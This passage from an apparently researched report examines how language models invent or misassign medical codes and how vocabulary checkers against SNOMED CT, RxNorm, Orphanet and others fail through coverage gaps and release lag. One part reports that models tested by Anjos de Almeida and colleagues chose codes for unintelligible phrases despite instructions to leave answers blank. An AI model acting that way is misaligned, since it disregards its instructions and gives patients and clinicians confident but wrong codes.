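| | Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 34.5% | 4.3% | 72.2% |
| Retrieval | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% | 15.6% |
| | Opus 4.6 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 20.4% |
| | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.6% | 19.6% |

(The last column is accuracy for supplied mentions and precision for the other settings.)

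The two measures of invented codes differ because models repeat real codes more often than invented ones. If a model writes the real code for high blood pressure eight times and two invented codes once each, invented codes make up 20% of all the codes it wrote but 67% of the distinct ones.

The paper's text mixes up these measures in places. Its conclusion says that at least 20% and up to nearly 55% of the codes the models produced don't exist, but in the tables that range is the share of distinct codes that don't exist. The conclusion also says that about a third of erroneous codes break the formatting rules, while the tables imply that 96% to 99% of the distinct non-existent codes do, nearly always because of a wrong check digit.

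That is more than the 90% expected if the models had chosen final digits at random. This may be partly because many of the possible shorter codes are already in use. An eight-digit code from the International Edition has a five-digit item number, so only 90,000 such codes are possible, while the vocabulary has more than 360,000 concepts. A made-up code with the right check digit may therefore belong to a real concept, in which case it counts as wrong instead of non-existent. Software could have caught nearly all the non-existent codes in this experiment with a few lines of arithmetic and no copy of SNOMED CT.

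The phrases for which models invented the most codes were mainly blood test abbreviations, such as MCV (average red blood cell volume) and RDW (variation in red blood cell size). In every setting without retrieval, at least half of the 100 worst phrases had a real code in the annotations, so the models invented codes even where real ones existed. They invented codes for rare concepts barely more often than for common ones (the correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invention was −0.04), and did slightly worse on specific concepts than on general ones.

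The Claude models tended to write numbers that looked like SNOMED CT codes. GPT-5.2 more often switched to another vocabulary. For MCV, it gave the correct LOINC code, 787-2, but also 33728-7, which stands for the largest dimension of a tumour. A program could look up a rejected code in other vocabularies before calling it invented, though it would still have to compare the names.

### Retired codes and foreign editions

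Retired codes made up about 4% to 5% of the distinct codes without retrieval and about 0.6% with it. They are counted in addition to the non-existent codes, because the release still lists retired codes.

Without retrieval, the models also mixed codes from the extensions of different countries and organisations. Depending on the setting, GPT-5.2 used five to eight extensions, Sonnet 4.5 used five to ten and Opus 4.6 used two to seven. When Opus used only two, one belonged to Britain's National Health Service and the other to Kaiser Permanente, an American healthcare company. Born and colleagues consider these errors subtle because each code is valid somewhere.

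Real foreign codes were probably rare, however. Well-formed codes missing from the US Edition made up at most 1.3% of the distinct codes in any setting, and real foreign codes can only be some of these.

Software that never invents codes can have the same problem. Amazon Comprehend Medical, a commercial linking service, returned only real codes in the test, but 3.5% of its distinct codes were retired, and its output included codes from 14 extensions across four continents.

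### What retrieval cost

With retrieval, the two Claude models produced one non-existent code each, and GPT-5.2 produced none. But GPT-5.2's precision fell to 16%, from 72% with quoted mentions, and the Claude models' precision fell almost as much.

In this experiment, deleting codes that failed a lookup would have worked far better than retrieval did. Of every 100 codes that GPT-5.2 wrote for quoted mentions without retrieval, about 72 were correct, 14 did not exist and 14 were real but wrong. With retrieval, about 16 were correct and 84 were real but wrong. Deleting the nonexistent codes from the first set would have left about 86, of which 84% were correct. With the same filter, 77% of the remaining codes would have been correct for Claude Opus and 88% for Claude Sonnet.

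The shallow search caused much of the problem. It returned only five concepts and compared the mention only with fully specified names, so "heart attack" had to score as similar to "Myocardial infarction (disorder)" without the synonyms that SNOMED CT provides. Born and colleagues kept these settings fixed to study how retrieval affects invented codes, and they did not try to find the best search. The prompt let the models reject all five candidates, but they evidently often accepted a poor one.

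The models also linked many more phrases when they used retrieval. The published precision and recall imply that GPT-5.2 proposed about 1.5 links for every annotated mention with retrieval and 0.6 without it. Some of the extra links were bound to count as errors because the annotators had marked nothing there. But those errors can't fully explain the worse results, because recall also fell, from 45% to 23%, and more links should have raised it.

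Many of the wrong codes were close to the right ones. With retrieval, GPT-5.2's macro IoU rose from 5% to 12%. On a version of the score that gives partial credit for similar concepts, GPT-5.2 rose from 25% to 41% and Opus from 27% to 45%. A similar concept is enough for an existence check, but a hospital that stores the code in a patient's record needs the right one.

The researchers' commercial interest and their annotation method could distort the precision figures. They re-annotated the summaries with a commercial language-processing engine, which they disclose is their own product, and then used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter the results, which removed 13% of the new links. The engine scored a macro IoU of 78% on the revised data, but they acknowledge that this is not a fair comparison. The annotations also exclude drugs, although the prompts asked for medications, so a correct drug code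 may have counted as an error. The counts of non-existent and retired codes are more reliable, because anyone with the March 2025 US Edition can look the codes up.

The prompts allowed very little reasoning because longer reasoning lowered accuracy in the study's trials. All three models now have successors, which may remember more codes.

### Billing codes since 2023

Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known earlier test, reported in *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*. In December 2023 they gave four models the official descriptions of more than 27,000 billing codes and asked for the codes. The models had no clinical notes to interpret, so the task tested little besides memory. GPT-4 did best, with 46% correct for ICD-9-CM (the older American diagnosis codes), 34% for ICD-10-CM and 50% for CPT (procedure codes).

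The paper reports invented codes as a share of the incorrect answers. The table converts the results for ICD-10-CM to shares of all answers.

| Model | Correct | Non-existent | Real but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.9% | 12.2% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18.2% | 14.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 4.8% | 35.6% | 59.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.5% | 29.8% | 68.6% |

Checking whether each code exists would have caught fewer than one in five of GPT-4's errors on ICD-10-CM. It would have caught even fewer on the other two lists, where nonexistent codes made up only about 2% of all GPT-4's answers for ICD-9-CM and about 3% for CPT. A billing office could also test for codes that are real but too vague for payment, which made up another 13% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM answers.

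The models did better on common codes. When Soroush and colleagues drew 200 ICD-10-CM codes in proportion to their use at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York, GPT-4 got 76% of them exactly right. A clinic would therefore see a lower error rate than in tests on the full list, and more of the errors would involve rare conditions.

Soroush and colleagues did not let the models look anything up, but later work did, and it got better results than Born and colleagues. *Large language models as medical code selectors* (Anjos de Almeida, de Camargo and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 437 short clinical phrases in Brazilian Portuguese. The models had to choose codes from the International Classification of Primary Care, which has about 1,300 categories. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.43 from memory and 0.70 to 0.74 when given search results. The best model, GPT-4.5, reached 0.87, and most models wrote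 almost no invalid codes.

The search engine had many more expressions to match against here. Its index held 73,563, or more than 50 for each category, including everyday terms and acronyms, and the models saw between 10 and 200 results. Taking the first result gave an F1 of 0.80, so the search accounted for most of the performance. The task was also easier than coding a discharge summary, because each phrase had already been extracted from its note and the list of codes was short.

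A model with access to the official list can still assign wrong codes when coding depends on rules that the list leaves out. In *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery*, Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to assign German procedure codes to 100 reports of operations on meningiomas, tumours of the membranes around the brain. A report counted as correct only if all the necessary codes were right.

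| What GPT-5 received with the report | Reports coded correctly | Hallucinated codes |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 44% | 105 |
| The official catalogue | 44% | 51 |
| Rules for coding these operations | 79% | 8 |
| Sample phrases with their codes | 70% | 2 |
| All three | 86% | 6 |

"Hallucinated" codes include both non-existent codes and real codes that the model misused. The two kinds were about equally common across the five versions. The 662-page catalogue halved the hallucinations but did not increase the number of correct reports. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because the catalogue describes the codes but gives little guidance on when to use them.

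Smaller models may benefit even less. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), some models kept producing corrupt ICD-10 codes and invented diagnoses after the software gave them reference material. A model may not use the correct codes it is given, so the codes it writes still need to be looked up afterwards.

The models that Anjos de Almeida and colleagues tested also seldom left the answer blank, although the prompt told them to leave it blank when no result was good enough. The models sometimes chose a code for an unintelligible phrase. Of the wrong selections the researchers analysed, 35% were for phrases too vague to have any relevant code. A model that does this would probably choose a real code for dimicillin too, and only comparing the code's name with "dimicillin" would catch the error.

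## What medical vocabularies leave out

Even a perfect linker raises false alarms about real terms that its vocabulary lacks. The vocabulary may lack the concept itself, or it may have the concept but not the name that the writer used. *Real-World Applicability of Multiple International Terminology Systems in Oncology* compared how several vocabularies represent terms from cancer care. RxNorm could record "Avastin 400 mg injection (bevacizumab)" in full. SNOMED CT could record the ingredient, dose form and strength, but it typically leaves out brand names. A checker that used only SNOMED CT might therefore accept "bevacizumab" but flag its brand name, "Avastin".

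A developer can fix a missing name by adding a synonym, but a missing concept has to come from another vocabulary or a new edition. Missing names are harder to count because nobody has a complete list of the names people use. *Quantifying the Impact and Extent of Undocumented Biomedical Synonymy* (2014) found that missing synonyms significantly reduce how well software matches names to concepts.

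Missing synonyms are especially a problem for rare diseases. *A hybrid framework with large language models for rare disease phenotyping* describes software that adds UMLS synonyms to Orphanet's list because different sources often use different names or acronyms for the same rare disease. Orphanet's own list has no English synonym for 1,722 of its 6,527 disorders (26%). Some of these may only ever have had one name, but a checker using Orphanet alone would flag every alternative name for the others.

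### Rare diseases

*The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition* (Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent counts of disorders in Orphanet's July 2025 release that have an exact match in other vocabularies. An exact match is an entry for the same disease, not a broader or narrower one. The table adds some older figures from *Rare diseases in ICD11*, which used the 2013 UMLS and a slightly different set of Orphanet entries. It also includes Mondo, a disease ontology from the Monarch Initiative, and MedDRA, a dictionary that drug regulators use.

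| Vocabulary | Exact match, 2013 | Exact match, 2025 | False alarms per 1,000 rare diseases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMLS | – | 99.6% | 4 |
| Mondo | – | 94.9% | 51 |
| SNOMED CT | 32% | 94.8% | 51 |
| MeSH | 23% | 41.9% | 581 |
| MedDRA | 14% | 22.3% | 777 |
| ICD-11 | – | 14.7% | 853 |
| ICD-10 | – | 6.4% | 936 |

The last column is calculated from the 2025 shares. The calculation assumes that the linking software makes no mistakes, that each disease comes up equally often, and that the writer always uses a name in the vocabulary. Real false-alarm rates would be higher wherever writers use names that the vocabulary lacks.

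SNOMED CT has improved so much that older warnings about its gaps in rare disease no longer hold. *Coverage of rare disease names in standard terminologies* (Fung, Richesson and Bodenreider, 2014) matched 6,519 rare diseases and found 44% in SNOMED CT, 21% in ICD-10-CM and 11% in ICD-9-CM. Its SNOMED CT figure is 12 points higher than the table's 2013 figure, which shows how much coverage figures depend on the list of diseases and the matching method.

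Lucano and colleagues also report that 97.4% of the disorders have at least one ICD-10 code, but Orphanet chose the closest available category for most of them because ICD-10 does not name the disease. Another 655 disorders appear in ICD-10's index or under a broader code, so a program that also searched those names would find about 16% of the disorders instead of 6%. The choice of file matters even more for ICD-11. The table uses ICD-11's statistical list, but 46% of the disorders have an exact entry in the ICD-11 Foundation, the larger database behind that list. Orphanet had not finished matching its disorders to ICD-11, so both ICD-11 figures could rise.

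The high scores for Mondo and SNOMED CT come partly from copying. Mondo imports Orphanet's published data every month, according to the Monarch Initiative's *Rare Diseases and Mondo*, and SNOMED International works with Orphanet to align their entries. The scores therefore measure how completely these vocabularies reproduce Orphanet's list. A disease that Orphanet lacks may be missing from all three.

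Orphanet leaves some real diseases out on purpose. To add a disorder, its editors need published descriptions of at least two unrelated patients, or of two relatives if there is a clear genetic cause. A disorder known from a single patient would be left out even if every doctor who examined the patient agreed that it was new. The same rule and review by medical experts make it harder for a planted disease such as bixonimania to get in.

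### Drugs, supplements and devices

A checker's drug coverage depends heavily on the country. RxNorm covers the American market, so *Semiautomatic mapping of a national drug terminology to standardised OMOP drug concepts* maps a national drug list to RxNorm together with a supplement called RxNorm Extension. A checker for British patients would need the UK's Dictionary of medicines and devices (dm+d), or it could wrongly flag a brand such as Monomil XL as invented.

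Dietary supplements are a problem even within the United States. RxNorm's rules for naming drugs were not designed for supplements, whose labels may include certifications, claims or the part of an animal that an ingredient came from. *Normalizing Dietary Supplement Product Names Using the RxNorm Model* describes software with extra categories for such details. The software increased coverage of product names by 32% over RxNorm, with an accuracy of 0.86, but the names still varied too much for it to handle them all. The remaining gaps matter for a patient-facing chatbot because patients often ask whether a supplement is safe to take with a prescribed drug.

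Medical device brand names are likely to cause similar false alarms. A checker would need manufacturers' catalogues or a device register, as well as a clinical vocabulary, to tell a real orthodontic bracket system from the invented ones in Allaf and Ozcan's questions.

### Names in other languages

Orphanet translates its preferred names into eight languages, and each version has at least 97.8% of them. The number of synonyms varies much more, with 14,546 in Dutch and 5,858 in Portuguese, so a Portuguese speaker who uses a less common name for a disease is more likely to get a false alarm than a Dutch speaker. A separate Chinese translation was last updated in June 2020.

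Definitions are even scarcer. Of the 6,527 disorders, 94% have a definition in English, 18% in Portuguese and only 17 disorders (0.3%) in Czech. A checker that has a language model read each definition before accepting a match would usually have to use the English one.

### Symptoms in everyday words

*From knowledge generation to knowledge verification* (Hamed, Crimi and colleagues, 2025) measured how many terms written by ChatGPT appear in medical ontologies. ChatGPT generated about 13,100 pairs, each linking a disease to a drug, a symptom or a gene and its biological process. The published prompt used GPT-4o. A program then looked for each term among the names and synonyms in a specialist ontology and accepted only exact matches.

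| Type of term | Ontology | Matches a main name | Matches a synonym | Matches either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diseases paired with drugs | Human Disease Ontology | 93.4% | 86.7% | 97.6% |
| Diseases paired with symptoms | Human Disease Ontology | 96.8% | 81.9% | 98.9% |
| Diseases paired with genes | Human Disease Ontology | 88.1% | 97.4% | not calculated |
| Drugs | ChEBI, an ontology of chemicals | 89.5% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
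| Genes and proteins | Gene Ontology | 80.2% | – | – |
| Genetic processes | Gene Ontology | 96.5% | – | – |
| Symptoms | Symptom Ontology | 49.3% | 24.5% | 61.1% |

The 39% of symptoms that failed to match seem to have failed because of their wording, not because they were wrong, although Hamed and colleagues call these match rates "accuracy". They inspected the unmatched symptoms, and none of their examples is invented. Some are everyday phrases, such as "sad mood" where the ontology has "depression". Others are too detailed, such as "rapid weight loss" instead of "weight loss", or combine two ideas, such as "bull's-eye rash". Inconsistent punctuation and missing synonyms caused further failures.

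The high match rates for diseases support the same reading, since a model that seldom invents diseases is unlikely to invent two-fifths of its symptoms. The prompt may also have encouraged everyday language, because its only example paired the disease "epistaxis" with the symptom "nosebleed", the ordinary word for the same thing. However, Hamed and colleagues did not count how many failures had each cause, so the study cannot give a rate of invention. They also did not explain the 9% of drug names that failed to match. Some may be real medicines missing from ChEBI, which lists chemicals, not products.

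Hamed and Lee (2025) call unmatched terms "unverified" rather than invalid in an earlier version of the study, also titled *From Knowledge Generation to Knowledge Verification*. A second test in the published paper shows how much the results depend on the reference source. They searched medical abstracts from three periods for the same disease and symptom pairs, and found 49% of the pairs in abstracts from 2009 to 2014, 53% in those from 2015 to 2019 and 62% in those from 2020 to 2024. Because the pairs didn't change, the rise came entirely from the abstracts.

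Adding synonyms would reduce these false alarms, but several of the ontology terms that Hamed and colleagues suggest are not true synonyms. A sad mood is not always depression. They compare "seizures" with "febrile convulsion", but seizures often occur without a fever. If a developer recorded each pair as equivalent, the checker would stop flagging the everyday phrase but would link it to a different condition. This matters little if the checker only tests whether a term exists, but it would be a serious error if the software also used the link to write a diagnosis into a patient's record.

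The symptom results probably understate the problem for a chatbot, because the model was prompted for ontology terms, which patients don't ask for. The pairings could also be wrong even when the names were real. Sample records link asthma to zidovudine, an HIV drug, and high cholesterol to fluoxetine, an antidepressant.

### Phrases built from real parts

Medical vocabularies will always have some gaps, because people can combine medical words faster than editors can list the combinations. *A harmonized SNOMED Clinical Terms components quality assurance framework* notes that some researchers distinguish a vocabulary's breadth (how many subjects it covers) from its depth (how much detail it gives on each). For example, a vocabulary can list dermatitis (inflammation of the skin) without a separate entry for the dermatitis that each drug might cause.

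Medical vocabularies can leave out terms for conditions that could occur, such as "levamisole dermatitis". *PhantomBench* lists it as an invented entry, but a patient could develop it because levamisole can damage the skin.

Recombining real words often produces a phrase that someone has already used. Jung and Gonen discarded 31,001 candidate phrases because they appeared in a large collection of documents. Of these, 5,549 appeared more than 1,000 times, but 3,402 appeared only once. If the documents containing those 3,402 phrases had been missing from the collection, the benchmark would have labelled the phrases non-existent.

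Jung and Gonen also checked whether some of the remaining entries exist under slightly different wording. Gemini 2.5 Flash suggested variants for 2,260 entries, and for 156 of these (6.9%) at least one variant appeared in the documents. The true share is lower, because a manual check of 42 such cases found that 13 of the variants meant something else. How a term looks is also little help in telling invented terms from real ones, since two fluent English speakers rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones, though they often disagreed with each other.

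SNOMED CT can represent a phrase that lacks its own entry through postcoordination, in which a user starts from an existing concept and adds relations to other concepts. In the oncology comparison, SNOMED CT could represent "adenocarcinoma of sigmoid colon" this way, while the Korean disease classification could not record the type of tumour. SNOMED CT could also mark a procedure as an emergency, which LOINC could not, and specify that an operation was for a malignant tumour, which the ICD-9-CM procedure codes could not.

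These simplified examples show how such combinations work:

| Phrase | Starting concept | Added relation | Is it real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenocarcinoma of the sigmoid colon | Cancer of the sigmoid colon | Associated morphology: adenocarcinoma | Yes |
| Levamisole dermatitis | Dermatitis | Causative agent: levamisole | Conceivable, but made as a fake |
| Amoxicillin fracture | Fracture of the thigh bone | Causative agent: amoxicillin | No |

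SNOMED CT's rules limit what kind of concept can fill each relation. For example, a causative agent can be a substance or an organism, but not a procedure. The rules don't require the combination to have ever occurred, so they permit a description of a broken leg caused by an antibiotic. A checker that accepted every permitted combination would pass many invented diseases, but restricting it to concepts with their own code would make it flag real descriptions.

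A developer could avoid this choice by giving composed phrases a separate verdict, such as "no entry of its own, but built from listed concepts". Coined names such as "dimicillin" would not qualify, because they have no parts to look up. Some invented phrases built from real terms, such as "urodynamic carotid stenosis", would probably not qualify either, because urine flow has no obvious relation to a narrowed neck artery. The software would still need other evidence, such as a published case, to decide whether levamisole dermatitis occurs.

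### What absence from a list can prove

Researchers who need invented names for experiments have to show that the names are not real. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad generated theirs with a program that learns which letter sequences are common in real names and combines similar ones. It produced 200 disease names, of which 181 were absent from the researchers' own list of diseases. They then searched the web for each of those 181 names and rejected 50, more than a quarter, leaving 131.

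Those 50 names could include real diseases, near-misspellings of real diseases, or both. For drugs, the researchers also discarded a name if the search returned a real drug that differed by one or two letters. They may have done the same for diseases, but not consistently, because the finished data includes "candigemia", which is one letter different from "candidemia", a bloodstream infection with the yeast Candida.

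The list would also omit many diseases that have no drug treatment, because Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compiled it from descriptions of what drugs in the DrugBank database treat. Checking the names against the UMLS would probably have caught some of the 50 before the web search.

They screened the drug names differently at first, discarding any that a program for finding chemical names in text recognised. This reduced 500 names to 315, and the web search reduced them to 243. The first step may have removed the most convincing inventions, because the program is more likely to recognise a made-up name that looks like a drug. The remaining names would include few like dimicillin, so a checker tested on them could seem better at rejecting invented drugs than it is.

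### Listed entries that are still doubtful

Finding a condition in a vocabulary also doesn't guarantee that it is a valid current diagnosis. Orphanet labels 325 of its disorders (5%) as "historic", because doctors described them before genetic testing and nobody has published anything on them for 25 years. Its editors keep them in case new research clarifies what they were. If a chatbot suggested one of these as a current diagnosis, an existence check would pass the answer. A better check would also look for the "historic" label and warn the user.

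Editors also withdraw entries. Between 2020 and 2025, Orphanet made 264 disorders inactive, for these reasons:

| Reason | Disorders |
|---|---|
| Obsolete: no valid reason to exist, for example because the concept was imprecise or a duplicate | 144 |
| Deprecated: now part of another concept | 94 |
| No longer rare enough | 26 |

All of these would have passed a check until the editors withdrew them, and would still pass one that uses an old copy of the list. Orphanet never deletes or reuses a code. It gives obsolete and deprecated entries a replacement, so a checker with a current copy can direct the user to it. For an obsolete disorder, however, the replacement is often only a broad group of diseases.

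Some entries are deliberately vague. Orphanet has a code for a rare disorder that remains undiagnosed after full investigation. Hospitals need the code to count these patients, but it doesn't name a disease. Other entries are contested or no longer widely used. ICD-10 has a code for neurasthenia, a nineteenth-century diagnosis of nervous exhaustion that ICD-11 no longer lists as a separate disorder. An answer that presents neurasthenia as an established disease would pass a check against ICD-10 but might fail one against ICD-11.

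### Combining several vocabularies

A developer can reduce false alarms, sometimes substantially, by accepting a term if any of several vocabularies contains it. In Orphanet's counts, SNOMED CT lacks an exact match for 336 rare disorders and the UMLS for 26. *Coverage of Phenotypes in Standard Terminologies* (Winnenburg and Bodenreider, 2014) found that SNOMED CT covered 30% of the abnormal features in the Human Phenotype Ontology, while the UMLS as a whole covered 54%. Those figures are old, but they show the same advantage for patients' signs and symptoms.

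Searching more vocabularies also returns poorer matches. *Assessing the Terminological Representation of Context Factors in Clinical Decision-Making* searched other vocabularies for 35 concepts missing from SNOMED CT, all about circumstances that influence doctors' decisions. The search found a match for every concept, mostly in MeSH or LOINC, but the researchers judged only 14 of the matches equal or equivalent in meaning. Another 12 were inexact, and 9 were too broad or too narrow.

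Invented terms benefit from a bigger list as well. Suppose that each listed name has a 1 in 100 million chance of resembling a particular invented term closely enough for the software to accept it. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of N names matches is:

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^N

A list of 1 million names would wrongly accept about 1% of invented terms, and a list of 18 million, roughly the size of the UMLS, would accept about 16%. The real increase should be smaller because many UMLS names are variants of one another or are in other languages. It would also depend on how loosely the software matches spellings.

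Merging vocabularies can still be worthwhile when inventions are rare, even if the system then catches fewer of them. For example, a system might check 10,000 mentions of diseases, 50 of them invented. With a vocabulary that lacks 5.1% of the real ones, it might catch 45 inventions and raise about 507 false alarms. With a merged vocabulary that lacks 0.4%, it might catch only 38 but raise about 40 false alarms. Nearly half of its flags would then be right, compared with 8% for the first vocabulary.

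A developer can catch some of the invented names that would otherwise be missed by comparing entity types and recording where each name came from. The software could then treat a name found only in one old or specialised source as weaker evidence than one shared by several independently edited vocabularies. Counting sources is misleading when they copy from each other, as Mondo does from Orphanet, because one editor's mistake can appear in several lists.

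## How long new conditions, drugs and procedures take to be listed

False alarms caused by lag stop once editors add the new entity and developers install the newer edition. On 1 April 2026, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Foundayo (orforglipron), Eli Lilly's weight-loss pill. If a patient had asked a chatbot about Foundayo the next day, a checker using RxNorm would almost certainly have flagged the name, as it would dimicillin.

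### The path into a checker

A new disease usually goes through seven steps before a checker recognises it:

1. Doctors describe it, often in a journal.
2. The doctors or an official body settle on a name.
3. Someone asks a vocabulary's editors to add it.
4. The editors review the request and write the entry.
5. The maintainer publishes the entry in a new edition.
6. A national centre includes that edition in its country's version.
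7. The checker's developer installs the national version.

The second step, naming the condition, can take weeks on its own. Health authorities in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization announced the name COVID-19 on 11 February 2020, 42 days later.

Requests for new SNOMED CT entries come from partner organisations such as Orphanet and from users of an online Content Request System, according to SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT September 2025 International Edition* (2025). Editors must finish an entry well before the release date. In the provisional timetable in SNOMED International's *July 2024 International Edition Release Schedule*, editing opened on 15 May and closed at noon on 6 June. The 25 days before publication on 1 July were set aside for updating the maps to ICD-10, testing the files and writing the release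 notes. An entry finished on 7 June would have had to wait for the August edition.

Countries don't have to adopt every monthly edition. SNOMED International's *Frequent releases of SNOMED CT International Edition support greater interoperability* (2022) allows members to stay on a twice-yearly schedule, and the planning notes in SNOMED International's *TOPIC 1* mention the difficulty of importing an edition every month. The United States has kept the slower schedule. Its edition of 1 September 2026 contains the international content of July 2026, plus 286 new concepts of its own, according to NLM's *SNOMED CT United States Edition* (2026). (NLM is the National Library of Medicine.)

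Missing the editing deadline by one day can therefore delay an entry by six months. If the 2026 deadline fell on the same date as in 2024, an international entry finished on 6 June reached American users 87 days later. One finished on 7 June will normally reach them in March 2027, after almost nine months, unless NLM adds the concept to the American supplement itself.

The last step, loading the new edition, can require changes to the software. SNOMED CT has raised the maximum length of a name from 255 to 4,096 characters, mainly to fit vaccines and other products with many ingredients, and American users should expect longer names from March 2027. Software that reserves only 255 characters might cut these names short or fail to load the edition until its developer fixes it.

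### Release schedules

The table shows how often the main vocabularies add new content. The last column gives the average time between finishing an entry and releasing it, which is half the interval between releases.

| Vocabulary | New content | Average wait for the next release |
|---|---|---|
| SNOMED CT, International Edition | Monthly | 2 weeks |
| SNOMED CT, US Edition | March and September | 3 months |
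| UMLS | May and November | 3 months |
| RxNorm, full release | First Monday of the month | 2 weeks |
| RxNorm, selected new data | Every Wednesday | 3 to 4 days |
| MeSH, main headings | Yearly | 6 months |
| MeSH, supplementary records | Every weekday | Less than a day, except at weekends |
| ICD-10-CM, American diagnosis codes | 1 October and 1 April | 3 months |
| ICD-10-PCS, American hospital procedures | 1 October and 1 April | 3 months |
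| CPT, American doctors' procedures | 1 January, with some codes for new technology on 1 July | 6 months for most codes |

In September 2023, SNOMED International moved its monthly release to the first of the month (*The SNOMED CT International Edition to be published on first day*, 2023). The RxNorm days come from NLM's *RxNorm Frequently Asked Questions*. NLM updates MeSH's supplementary records from Monday to Friday. These records mostly cover chemicals, drugs and rare diseases, so a new drug may appear there long before it could get a main heading.

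Billing codes are unusual in that officials publish them before they take effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) posted the ICD-10-CM changes for October 2025 on 10 June, nearly four months early. For the April updates, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announces the new file about six weeks ahead. A checker that installed these files at once could recognise a new code on the day it took effect. It would also need to store each code's start date, because a new code is invalid for visits before that date.

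The contents of the UMLS are already old when each edition comes out. The November 2025 edition used a RxNorm file dated 2 September, according to NLM's *New and Updated Sources (Expanded Representation Information)* (2025). That edition remained the newest until 4 May 2026, when its RxNorm data was eight months old. Developers who choose the UMLS for its size should therefore add the current RxNorm file separately.

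Publishers also sometimes miss scheduled updates. NLM published no weekly RxNorm files in October and November 2025 and no full release in November, according to its *RxNorm Release Notes* (2025). If the October release came out on time, users went eight weeks without an update. The FDA approved 46 new drugs that year, according to its *Novel Drug Approvals for 2025*, so at the average rate it would have approved about seven during the gap.

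### Estimating the wait

A simple estimate of the average wait adds the editing time to half of each release interval:

average wait = editing time + (interval between vocabulary releases ÷ 2) + (interval between product updates ÷ 2)

The formula uses half of each interval because an entry is equally likely to be ready at any point between two releases. If editing takes two months, the vocabulary comes out every six months and the product updates every three, the average wait is 2 + 3 + 1.5 = 6.5 months. An entry that just missed both releases would take 11 months, and one that was ready just before both would take little more than two.

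This is too optimistic when editing closes long before the release. The table adds that delay for two national editions of SNOMED CT, using the 6 June deadline and the same assumptions about editing and product updates. Australia publishes its edition monthly, and the 31 July 2026 edition already contained the July international content, according to NCTS's *SNOMED CT-AU 31 July 2026 release note* (2026).

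| Average time, in months | Simple formula | US Edition | Australian edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Waiting for the next deadline | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |
| From the deadline to the national release | 0 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Waiting for the product's next update | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 6.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |

The checker's developer controls only the last of these delays. Installing updates monthly instead of quarterly would save an average of one month, but an American user would still wait more than eight months. NLM lets developers automate the downloads, so frequent updates need not take much work. The two months for editing is an assumption, and the actual time probably differs a lot between a routine drug entry and a disputed disease.

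The number of real entities missing from a vocabulary at any moment is the number that appear each year multiplied by the average wait in years. With 46 new drugs a year, a wait of 6.5 months would leave about 25 missing, and a wait of two weeks would leave about two. Either number is tiny beside the thousands of drugs in RxNorm, but patients are likely to ask about new drugs more than most, because approvals make the news. If the check wrongly flags a new drug as invented, a model trained before the approval can't be relied on to correct the error, because it often won't know the drug either.

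### One drug, from approval to RxNorm

How long a drug such as Foundayo takes to be listed depends on which file the checker uses. RxNorm gets information about new products partly from the electronic labels that manufacturers file with the FDA. In its approval letter, the FDA gave Eli Lilly 14 days to file the label for Foundayo.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 March | Date of the label data in RxNorm's April release |
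| 1 April | The FDA approves Foundayo, and its label takes effect |
| 6 April | RxNorm's April release, with label data too old to include Foundayo |
| 25 April | Date of the label data in RxNorm's May release |
| 4 May | RxNorm's May release, the first full one that could take Foundayo from its label |

NLM's *RxNorm Release Notes* (2026) for April and May give the dates of the label data. A checker that used only full releases would therefore have had to wait about 33 days for Foundayo, if NLM's editors processed its label in time for the May release. NDCList's *Foundayo Tablet, Film Coated*, a third-party copy of the data, shows that RxNorm had 12 concepts for the product by June.

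The weekly files could have listed Foundayo sooner. NLM started them in October 2008 to carry information from new labels, including those of newly approved drugs, according to NLM Technical Bulletin's *RxNorm Now Issued in Weekly and Monthly Releases* (2008). At the time, each file covered labels received by the previous Friday. If that rule still holds, Foundayo could have appeared between 8 April and 22 April, depending on when Eli Lilly filed the label.

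Users of the UMLS probably waited longest for Foundayo. If the May 2026 edition used a two-month-old RxNorm file, as the previous edition did, the file was too old to include the brand name. The name would then not have appeared until the November edition, at least seven months after the approval. The ingredient, orforglipron, may have been listed sooner, because researchers were publishing trials of it for years before patients could buy it.

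An intermediary that redistributes a vocabulary can add further delay. In *Lag time on RxNorm updates?*, a thread on the forum of the research network OHDSI, a user searched the network's download site for the RxNorm code for margetuximab, a cancer drug the FDA had approved on 16 December 2020. RxNorm had assigned a code, but the user could not find it because the site still offered a RxNorm copy dated 4 January 2021. The site did list the drug under HemOnc, a specialist cancer vocabulary, so searching several vocabularies also helps with lag.

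### Diseases in an emergency and in ordinary times

Doctors can diagnose a new disease without a regulator approving it first, so how soon it is listed depends on how urgently the editors act. When COVID-19 was named in February 2020, SNOMED International still published only on 31 January and 31 July (*The July 2021 SNOMED CT International Edition Release is now available*, Journal of Cyber Policy, 2021). The disease had just missed the January edition and would normally have waited more than five months for the next, but SNOMED International issued an interim release in March. The CDC also brought forward the American billing code, U07.1, from 1 October to 1 April 2020, which cut the wait after the naming from 233 days to 50.

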